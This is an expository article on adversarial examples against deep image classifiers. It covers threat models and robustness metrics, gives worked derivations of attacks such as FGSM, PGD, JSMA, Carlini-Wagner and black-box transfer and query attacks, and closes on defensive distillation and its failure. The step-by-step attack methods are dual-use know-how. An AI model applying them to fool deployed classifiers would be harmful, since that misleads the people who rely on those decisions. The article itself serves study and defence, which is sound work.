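# Adversarial robustness of deep networks and the reliability of their decisions

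## What an adversarial example is and what a reliable decision requires

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output, while a person would still judge the input as before. Most research on adversarial examples concerns deep neural networks that classify images. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), reproduces the standard illustration, in which the network GoogLeNet correctly labels a photograph as a panda. When a faint pattern of noise is added to the photograph, the network labels it a gibbon with high confidence, although the two pictures look alike.

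According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), malicious people could exploit adversarial examples, and a learning algorithm susceptible to them may not be very reliable to begin with. Solving one of these problems does not necessarily solve the other.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a label. A grey-scale image of h by w pixels is a list x of hw numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white); a colour image has three numbers per pixel. As Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the network passes x through a series of layers, and the last layer before the output produces one score for each class. These scores are the logits, Z(x) = (z₁, …, zₘ), and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function then turns them into positive numbers that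 add up to 1:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and ship become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, here cat, and 0.67 is the network's confidence score.

A gradient is the list of a function's slopes, one for each variable. Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the network's weights, with the images held fixed. An attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient of some output with respect to the input. This gradient has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the output rises as that pixel gets brighter. Suppose a simple classifier of four-pixel images computes the margin of cat over dog as g(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₄. Its input gradient is (3, −2, 0, 1). Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the margin by 0.03, brightening the second by as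 much lowers it by 0.02, and brightening the third has no effect. In a deep network the gradient differs from image to image, but the chain rule still gives all of its entries in one backward pass through the layers.

### The discovery

People were fooling learned classifiers well before deep networks came into use. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the research back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping the message readable. Some researchers then hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files that their most aggressive evasion strategy beat for only 0.025% of the files. Biggio and Roli point out that the strategy was suited to linear classifiers, so its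 failure against a nonlinear one did not show whether a better attack would succeed.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, introduced a better attack that followed the input gradient of the classifier's score step by step, within a fixed distance of the starting point. They altered a handwritten "3" until a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, labelled it a "7", though it hardly resembled one. In PDF files the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, and 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, because their score is nearly flat far from the boundary between classes, so the gradient gave the search no direction to follow. Once the team added a term that drew the search towards typical harmless files,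 the attack could evade neural networks too.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the phenomenon in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group wanted to understand what such networks learn. The group looked for the smallest change to an image that would change its label, and expected the object or its background to be visibly transformed. Instead, the changes were almost invisible. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled every altered picture in the paper's illustration an ostrich, and the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1.

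The direction in which the pixels change matters a great deal. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%; adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced it to zero. Szegedy and colleagues also found that the changes carry over between networks. They trained one network on half of the digit data and another on the other half, then altered test images to fool the first. When the changes were enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1, the second network misclassified 43% of those images, compared with less than 3% for random noise of the same size. So the weakness is not specific to one training run. Theorists are still working on why it exists, most recently in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

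### The definition, and three ways to measure a change

Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to an image x, and δ for the perturbation, the list of changes to its pixels. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, represent the true class by a labelling oracle O, which in practice means a panel of people. Take an image that the classifier gets right, so that f(x) = O(x) = y. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example within the perturbation budget ε if

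‖δ‖ ≤ ε, f(x + δ) ≠ y and O(x + δ) = y,

with every pixel value still between 0 and 1. The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of how large the change is. Asking people about every altered image is expensive, so researchers usually check the budget and the classifier's label and take the human verdict for granted. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, state the assumption openly: a small enough change leaves the true class as it was. Szegedy and colleagues set no budget in advance and searched for the smallest δ that produces a chosen wrong label.

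Three norms dominate the literature. L0 counts the pixels that change (strictly it is no norm, since doubling a change leaves the count the same). L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squares. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. Applied to the four-pixel image x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.80, 0.40), they rank the same perturbations quite differently:

| Perturbation δ | Altered image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
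|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) | (0.23, 0.46, 0.80, 0.40) | 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| (0.02, 0.02, −0.02, 0.02) | (0.22, 0.52, 0.78, 0.42) | 4 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0.30) | (0.20, 0.50, 0.80, 0.70) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

An L∞ budget of 0.03 allows only the faint change to all four pixels, while an L0 budget of 1 allows only the single large change. Real images are much larger. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 3,072 numbers, and the usual L∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. An attacker can shift every number by that much and stay within the budget, even though the change has an L2 length of about 1.7. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no such distance captures human perception exactly.

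### Threat models

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues ask even researchers with no interest in security to provide one, because no experiment could contradict the claim without it.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides attacks by goal into untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong class, and targeted attacks, which must produce one chosen class. Some attackers care about only one kind of error. A malware author, for example, wants a detector to classify a malicious program as harmless and gains nothing if it classifies a harmless program as malicious. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) also lists a weaker goal, lowering the network's confidence. This would matter wherever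 somebody acts on the confidence as well as the label.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the weights and the details of any defence. A grey-box attacker has the model but does not know about the defence. A black-box attacker knows neither the model nor the defence but can often send inputs and observe the outputs. Usage varies, and the grey-box attacker in Biggio and Roli's survey knows the type of classifier but not its weights or training data. Keeping the model secret gives little protection. In the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, an attacker who developed the attack on a substitute classifier, trained on just 100 files, did only slightly worse than one with full knowledge. Carlini and colleagues therefore apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure when everything about its design is public. They allow a secret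 that works like a key, provided the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input can qualify. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box tests became standard because they permit the strongest attacks and so give the most accurate measurement.

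A norm and a budget usually define the permitted change, but the task can impose its own rules, such as a ban on deleting anything from a PDF. Carlini and colleagues admit that the norm-bounded attacker is a poor match for real threats. They defend using it because a network that fails against this limited attacker will almost certainly fail against a realistic one. However, a network that withstands the limited attacker may still fail against a realistic one.

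### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack has searched for a harmful δ for each image within a stated budget. If a network classifies 9 of 10 test images correctly and the attack finds a harmful change for 4 of those 9, clean accuracy is 90% and robust accuracy is 50%. A better attack might find a harmful change for a fifth image, which would lower robust accuracy to 40% without any change to the network. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, which is much harder to obtain.

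Random testing cannot replace the search for adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

The gap between clean and robust accuracy has persisted. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%. The paper's best network reached a robust accuracy of 74%, a record at the time, at the 8/255 budget against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

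### Reliability and fidelity

A classifier's decisions are reliable if they are correct, consistent and calibrated over the conditions in which people use the system, including blurred pictures and unfamiliar cameras. A calibrated network correctly classifies about 80% of the images to which it assigns a confidence of 80%. Robust accuracy, which is accuracy under attack, does not measure calibration, so a network that assigns 99.9% confidence to every answer, right or wrong, can score the same as one whose confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong.

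Fidelity is the narrower requirement that a decision change when, and only when, the relevant content of the input changes. Resistance to adversarial examples covers only cases where the relevant content stays the same, and a classifier can easily satisfy that half of the requirement without the other. Papernot and colleagues measure robustness by the average size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. They note that if every possible input counted, the ideal robust classifier would be a constant function, which they call "not a very interesting classifier". It gives every image the same label, so no perturbation can change its decision. On a test set with ten equally common classes, its accuracy of 10%, with or without an attack, would reveal the problem. With unequal classes, accuracy can hide it. If 95 of 100 scans come from healthy patients, a classifier that always answers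 "healthy" has a clean accuracy of 95% and a robust accuracy of 95% under any attack and any budget, but it misses every sick patient.

Defended networks can show a milder form of the same fault. Tramèr and colleagues study invariance adversarial examples, in which a change within the budget alters the true class but not the network's label. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten "3" into a "5", but overly insensitive networks still label it "3". The team's automated method takes an image, finds the nearest image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and moves the original towards it. People then label the result. The team tested such images on a network with a proof of robustness. For 87% of test images, the proof guaranteed that the network would keep the correct original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On images altered within that budget,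 the network's label matched the human labellers' in 60% of cases when the changes were automated and 12% when the researchers made them by hand. The proof was valid, but the budget it covered was large enough to turn one digit into another.

Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks robust to changes below 0.1, a much smaller budget than the extreme 0.4, were more prone to this error than undefended ones. They explain that the smallest change that alters the true class differs from image to image, so a single ε will be too strict for some images and too lax for others. Choosing a better distance measure is not an easy fix, because one that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would already amount to a perfect classifier.

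The team used only handwritten digits in these experiments because nobody had achieved strong robustness on anything harder. Bartoldson and colleagues later found the same problem in photographs at the usual 8/255 budget. In a small study, people agreed with the original labels on only about 90% of the attacked images, because the rest no longer fitted their labels. To reach 100% robust accuracy on that benchmark, a network would have to keep the original label on images that people had good reason to label differently.

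### Two claims inside one hope

Much of the work on defences is motivated by more than security, in the hope that a network that ignores small irrelevant changes will also decide more reliably. Papernot and colleagues expected that smoothing a network's response around each training image would help it generalise to images outside the training set. In an encouraging early result, Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the training of a small digit classifier, and its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% under weight decay alone and around 1.3% with dropout, two common methods of reducing overfitting. The improvement over dropout is small, and digit classification is among the easiest image classification tasks.

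The hope that defending a network will make its decisions reliable contains two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first is that a defended network keeps its correct answers even when an attacker who knows the defence searches all the perturbations within the budget for one that causes an error. The second is that the same network makes better decisions when nobody attacks it, with fewer errors, better calibration, and more stability when the picture is foggy or the camera is new.

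Carlini and colleagues connect adversarial robustness to reliability by arguing that if a powerful adversary cannot make a system misbehave, chance is unlikely to do so either. But this argument covers only disturbances within the attacker's budget, and fog can change an image by far more than a budget of 8/255 per pixel allows. Szegedy and colleagues, by contrast, conjectured that adversarial examples occupy pockets of extremely low probability, which lie close to virtually every image but almost never appear in natural data. If they are right, a defence could eliminate every one of those pockets without changing the error rate on ordinary photographs.

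## How attacks find the perturbation

The reliability of a robust accuracy figure depends on the search used to find perturbations. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, divide the search algorithms into two families. Fixed-budget attacks hold ε constant and look for the most damaging change within it, while minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest change that alters the label. Szegedy and colleagues' original method, a minimum-norm attack, minimised a weighted sum of the squared L2 length of δ and the network's loss on the chosen wrong label, then repeated the search with different weights. It worked reliably but took a lot of computation for every image.

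### One step: the fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the search with a single step, called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The step is meant to maximise the training loss J(x, y), usually the cross-entropy −log F(x)ᵧ, where F(x)ᵧ is the probability the network gives to the correct class y. The loss is near zero when that probability is near 1 and grows as the probability falls.

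Let g be the gradient of J with respect to the pixels. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Under an L∞ budget, each δᵢ can be anything between −ε and ε, whatever the other pixels do. Each term is therefore largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, which gives

δ = ε · sign(g).

The attack needs one backward pass through the network. In the four-pixel classifier above, the margin of cat over dog is 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₄. An attacker who wants it to label a picture of a cat as a dog, with ε = 0.03, darkens the first and fourth pixels by 0.03, brightens the second by 0.03 and leaves the third alone. The margin falls by 0.09 + 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.18.

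For a linear classifier, this step is the best possible attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. A deep network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People can still read the digits easily after a change this large because the originals are practically black and white. The panda image was misclassified as a gibbon at a much smaller ε of 0.007.

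### Why many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier for 100 by 100 grey-scale images has 10,000 inputs, one per pixel, and its score is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Suppose every weight is 0.1 or −0.1 and an attacker may change each input by 0.01. Changing one input moves the score by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, which is negligible. But if the attacker chooses the sign of every change to push the score toward the wrong class, the score shifts by 10,000 × 0.001 = 10.

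If each sign is instead chosen independently at random, each contribution is 0.001 or −0.001 with equal probability, so the expected total is zero. Each contribution has a variance of 0.001² = 0.000001. Because the contributions are independent, their variances add, so the total has a variance of 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01 and a standard deviation of √0.01 = 0.1. A random change of the same size per pixel therefore typically shifts the score by about 0.1, a hundredth of the shift the attacker achieves.

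In general, with n inputs, weights of size m and a step of ε, the chosen signs give a shift of εmn and random signs give a typical shift of εm√n, so the ratio is √n. When the weights differ in size, the ratio is Σ|wᵢ| / √(Σwᵢ²), which is at most √n, so the example has the largest possible ratio.

Suppose the score is the logarithm of the odds of cat against dog. A score of 5 corresponds to 99.3% confidence in cat. The attacker's change to the input lowers the score to −5, which is 99.3% confidence in dog, while a typical random change leaves the confidence in cat above 99.2%. Both changes have an L∞ size of 0.01. With a million inputs, an attacker's change of the same L∞ size would lower the score by 1,000.

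The same arithmetic fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that random noise causes fewer errors on handwritten digits than much smaller adversarial changes. The digits have 784 pixels, so the factor would be at most 28. The arithmetic also explains why training on noisy images protects poorly against an attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with a random ε added to or subtracted from each pixel, it still misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM images.

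### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The gradient describes the network only near the point where the attacker computes it. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took several smaller steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied this iterated form under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). Its update is

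xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xᵏ, y)) ),

where k counts the steps, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the permitted region. Under an L∞ budget the projection simply clips each pixel. A pixel that began at 0.50 under a budget of 0.03 must stay between 0.47 and 0.53, so if a step takes it to 0.54, the projection puts it back to 0.53. PGD approximately solves the same problem as FGSM, maximising J over all δ within the budget, and a single step of size ε from the original image is exactly FGSM. (The name says "descent" because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

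The extra steps matter most against networks that resist FGSM. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to withstand attacks at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7-step PGD and 45.8% against 20-step PGD. Testing it with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by ten points. Weak testing can even produce impossible results. The team mentions an earlier defence reported to be 70% accurate at ε = 0.7, although an attacker allowed to change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

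Gradient methods can stop at a local maximum, where every small move lowers the loss even though a much higher peak may exist elsewhere. To find out how serious this is, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima it found were about as far apart as randomly chosen points, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. The team conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD does, but acknowledged that the experiment does not rule out an isolated higher peak that gradient methods miss.

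### How linear are real networks?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers make networks easier to train by using nearly linear components, such as the ReLU, a unit that passes on positive inputs and otherwise outputs zero. If the argument is right, the arithmetic of the 10,000-input example also applies to deep networks. When the team moved an image along the FGSM direction, the network's logits followed nearly straight segments, and wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. This suggests that adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than the isolated pockets that Szegedy, a co-author of both papers, had earlier proposed. Carlini and Wagner later measured the target class's logit along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, using 1,000 test images each of digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and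 found a linear correlation above 0.9.

Other measurements go against the account. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM caused an error rate of 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, for every ε from 2/255 to 32/255. If the loss kept rising linearly, a step sixteen times longer should have fooled the network far more often. Mądry and colleagues found that as the budget grew, the best perturbations resembled the gradient at the original image less, and some pointed against it.

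The most direct test of the linear account comes from *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced a way to calculate exactly where a network's response bends along a line between two inputs. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and under the strict form of the account, an image and its FGSM version should lie on the same linear piece. The paper found that they lay on different pieces, and that the response was less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. It concluded that this falsifies the account's basic assumption.

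That conclusion is fair for the strict version. The result does not rule out a looser version, because a path can cross many pieces and still be nearly straight overall, which would reconcile this result with the correlation that Carlini and Wagner measured. The sum over many inputs is enough to make a linear classifier fragile, and it explains why a single step works so well on deep networks at small budgets. It predicts poorly how a network behaves across a large budget, which is why serious attacks recompute the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that linearity did not explain all of their network's mistakes, but they called it the primary cause of the vulnerability, which is more than these measurements support.

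### Changing few pixels: the saliency-map attack

FGSM and PGD change almost every pixel slightly. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, instead tried to change as few pixels as possible, by any amount, until the network gives a chosen target label t. Their Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) computes the slope of every output with respect to every pixel, a table that mathematicians call the Jacobian. For each pixel i, let

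- aᵢ be the slope of the target class's output, and
- bᵢ be the sum of the slopes of all the other outputs.

A pixel is useful to the attack if brightening it raises the target class's score and lowers the combined score of the other classes. If aᵢ is the slope of the target's score with respect to pixel i, and bᵢ is the sum of the other classes' slopes, the pixel's saliency is aᵢ · |bᵢ| when aᵢ is positive and bᵢ is negative, and zero otherwise. The attack sets the pixels with the highest saliency to full brightness, recomputes the slopes and repeats until the label changes or it reaches a limit on the number of pixels.

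Very few single pixels both raise the target class's output (a > 0) and lower the sum of the other classes' outputs (b < 0), so the attack scores pairs. In the paper's example, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Neither qualifies alone, but together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which meets both conditions. These values are possible only if the attacker uses logits. Softmax probabilities add up to 1, so any change that raises the target's probability lowers the sum of the others by the same amount, and the first condition guarantees the second.

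On handwritten digits, Papernot and colleagues reached the chosen label in 97.10% of cases, changing an average of 4.02% of the pixels, about 32 out of 784, in under a second per image. The search is greedy and never reconsiders a pixel it has changed, so it may not find the smallest set that works. The amount of computation also grows quickly with image size. An ImageNet picture in Carlini and Wagner's format has 268,203 numbers, and scoring all the pairs would take about 70 billion operations at every step.

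### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the minimum-norm problem in order to test a defence called defensive distillation. Their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

where the first term keeps the change small and the second pushes the network towards the target class t. They built f from the logits:

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ ).

The inner expression is the logit margin, which is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. If the logits for cat, dog and ship are 2, 1 and 0 and the target is dog, the margin is 2 − 1 = 1. With κ = 0, the term f reaches zero when dog draws level with cat, and from then on the attack only shrinks δ. With κ = 5, f keeps falling until dog leads by 5, which means odds of about 148 to 1 if there are only two classes. So κ sets how confident the wrong answer must be, and a higher κ requires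 a larger change.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f, and the best produced perturbations about three times smaller than the worst. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, performed badly because its slope varies so much, from an average of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image to about 2⁻¹ near the adversarial one. If c is large enough to start the search, the cross-entropy term overwhelms the distance term as soon as the search makes progress. The logit margin has a much steadier slope, so one value of c can work throughout.

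Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so the attacker writes each pixel as ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1), which always lies in that range, and searches freely over w. The attacker then uses binary search to look for the smallest c that still produces the target label. Image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and rounding to these levels can undo a very small perturbation, so Carlini and Wagner rounded every result before checking whether the attack had succeeded.

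The other two norms, L0 and L∞, need special treatment because an optimiser cannot follow their gradients. For L0, Carlini and Wagner ran the L2 attack, froze the pixel that contributed least, and repeated this until the attack failed. Their method starts with all the pixels and removes those the attack does not need, whereas JSMA starts with none and adds them. The L∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so reducing the change to one pixel lets the change to another grow. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalised every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by a tenth each time the attack succeeded.

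For each image, Carlini and Wagner picked a random wrong label as the target and compared how large a change each attack needed. The table gives the average size over successful attempts, with the success rate in brackets. MNIST is the standard set of handwritten digits.

| Attack | Norm | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | L0 | 16 (100%) | 13 (100%) | 410 (100%) |
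| JSMA on logits | L0 | 56 (100%) | 58 (100%) | – (0%) |
| Carlini-Wagner | L∞ | 0.16 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) |
| FGSM | L∞ | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| Iterated FGSM | L∞ | 0.19 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) |

Before the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best L2 method was DeepFool, which treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest class boundary and repeats. DeepFool accepts any wrong label, so it is fairest to compare it with the Carlini-Wagner attack on the easiest target for each image. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average L2 change of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. Its advantage was smallest for L∞, where iterated FGSM did slightly better on the easiest CIFAR-10 targets, at 0.0078 against 0.0092. The Carlini-Wagner attacks for L2 and L∞ were 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier ones, but none took more than a few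 minutes per image.

Carlini and Wagner say that they could give an ImageNet image any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. This changes each pixel by one brightness level, about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, which nobody could see. On average, their attack needed a change of 0.004 to cause any wrong label, 0.006 (about one and a half levels) to produce a randomly chosen label, and 0.01 (about two and a half levels) to produce the least likely label. Flipping the lowest bit is therefore typically enough to cause an error, but it is enough to choose which error only for some images. Even the larger changes would be very hard to see.

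Cinà and colleagues summarise a comparison of 102 gradient attacks on nine networks. Four attacks consistently did best, including APGD, a descendant of PGD. They scored each attack by how close it came to the best result of all the attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, because the two versions differed in details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A tester using the weaker version could conclude that a weak network was robust.

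### Attacking a network without seeing inside it

All of these methods need the network's gradient, which an attacker cannot compute directly if the weights are secret. One way around this is a transfer attack, in which the attacker trains or downloads a surrogate network for the same task, computes the adversarial example on it, and submits the result to the hidden target.

Goodfellow and colleagues used their linear account to explain why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar data learn similar weights, so a perturbation direction that fools one tends to fool another. They made adversarial digits using a deep network and showed them to a simple linear one. When both networks were wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The rate was only 54.3% for a radial basis function network, which is much less linear. A rival explanation, which does not require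 linearity, is that networks rely on the same predictive patterns that people cannot perceive.

The surrogate's class boundaries differ somewhat from the target's, so an example that only just crosses the surrogate's boundary may not cross the target's. A larger κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack moves the example further into the wrong class, which makes it more likely to cross the target's boundary too.

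The attacker can also query the target directly, without a surrogate. If the system returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. In the four-pixel classifier, brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the margin by 0.03, which gives the correct slope of 0.03/0.01 = 3. Estimating one gradient this way for a CIFAR-10 image takes one query for the unaltered image and one for each of its 3,072 numbers, or 3,073 in total. Attacks that need fewer queries don't estimate the gradient. The Square attack changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps a change if the scores show that it helped. Other attacks, such as HopSkipJump, need only the label and move along the boundary between classes. None of these attacks uses the true gradient, so a defence that only makes the gradient useless does not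 stop them.

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet at an L∞ budget of 4/255, counting any wrong label as a success. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, all but two attacks changed the label of more than 40% of the images, and the strongest, a transfer method called LGV, changed about 90%. Keeping this network's internals secret therefore gave it almost no protection. Against a ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples, every attack succeeded on less than 17% of the images.

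Part of that protection came from the secrecy, since hiding a robust network makes it harder to attack, at least with the methods that Djilani and colleagues tried. AutoAttack, a white-box attack with full access to the same defended network, succeeded on 44% of images, compared with 16% for Square, the best of the black-box attacks. On Swin-L, the most robust single network in the study, AutoAttack succeeded on 26% of images, Square on about 9%, and the transfer attacks on little more than 1%.

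Some of the transfer attacks failed because they used ordinary surrogates against robust targets. Djilani and colleagues repeated them with robust surrogates. The success rate of BASES, an attack that uses the target's outputs to reweight a group of surrogates, rose from 1.3% to 12.6% against the robust Swin-L but fell from 81% to 18% against the ordinary ResNet-50. The researchers compared input gradients on 1,000 images and found that robust networks resemble one another more than they resemble ordinary ones, even when their designs differ. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same pattern on CIFAR-10 in 2017. PGD examples from an ordinarily trained copy of their robust network left its accuracy at 86.0%, slightly below its accuracy on clean images, but examples from a second robust copy reduced it to 64.2%. Keeping a network secret therefore protects it less if an attacker guesses how it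 was trained, and anyone can download robust networks to use as surrogates.

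## Defensive distillation and why it failed

Most of the attacks above use the gradients of a network's output, so an obvious defence is to train a network whose output barely changes when the pixels change. Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, seemed to achieve this with almost no loss of accuracy. In their tests, it cut the success rate of an attack on handwritten digits from 95.89% to 0.45%. Within a year, Carlini and Wagner had broken the defence on every image they tried.

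### Ordinary distillation

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) developed distillation as a way to compress networks. A large network, or a group of networks that vote, is often more accurate than a small one but takes too much computation to run for many users. Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the large one, the teacher.

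The teacher's probabilities, called soft labels, carry more information than the original all-or-nothing labels, called hard labels. The hard label for a photograph of a BMW gives only the correct class. The soft label also gives a tiny probability for "garbage truck" and a far smaller one for "carrot", so the student can learn that a BMW is much more like a garbage truck than a carrot.

An accurate teacher is usually so confident that the small probabilities hardly affect the student's training. One handwritten 2 might have a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and another 2 might have the reverse. The difference shows which digit each one resembles, but it contributes almost nothing to the training loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

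F(x)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Setting T = 1 gives the ordinary softmax. For example, logits of 10, 5 and 0 for cat, dog and ship give probabilities of 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005 at T = 1. At T = 5 the inputs to the softmax are 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order of the classes stays the same, but the student can now learn from the difference between dog and ship. As T grows further, all the probabilities approach the same value.

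The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher and then runs at T = 1. On MNIST, a large network made 67 errors on the 10,000 test digits, and a smaller one trained only on hard labels made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it also learned to match the large network's soft labels at T = 20. In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's bias against the missing class, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probability of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

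### The defensive procedure

Papernot and colleagues kept the soft labels but gave up the compression, so their student is as large as its teacher. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a teacher on the hard labels, with the softmax at a high temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at T, and record its probabilities as new labels.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on the same images with the new labels, again at T.
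4. Set the temperature to 1 and put the second network, called the distilled network, into use.

The defender never has to generate an adversarial example, and the distilled network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

Papernot and colleagues gave two reasons why this should help, one of which concerns the labels. A hard label sets the target probability of the correct class to 1, even when the image is a badly written 7 that looks like a 1. A teacher might give that image 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". They argued that soft labels like these stop the network from fitting individual images too tightly, which should make it more consistent on similar images. They also noted that the student's loss is lowest when it reproduces the teacher's probabilities exactly, so perfect training would make the student behave just like the teacher and be no harder to attack. But they argued that real training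 only approximates this optimum, and reported that the student was more robust in their experiments.

The other reason concerns the slopes that an attacker follows. At temperature T, the slope of class i's probability with respect to pixel j is

∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · Fᵢ · Σₗ Fₗ · (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ).

This is a compact form of the team's formula for the entries of the Jacobian. The team concluded that for fixed logits, a higher temperature T makes every entry smaller, both because of the factor 1/T in front and because the softmax divides the logits by T.

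This does not always hold, even with fixed logits, because a moderate temperature makes the slopes of a confident network steeper. With two classes and a logit gap of 5, for example, the factor that multiplies the slope of the gap, F₁F₂/T, is 0.0066 at T = 1, rises to 0.039 at T = 5 and falls to 0.0025 at T = 100.

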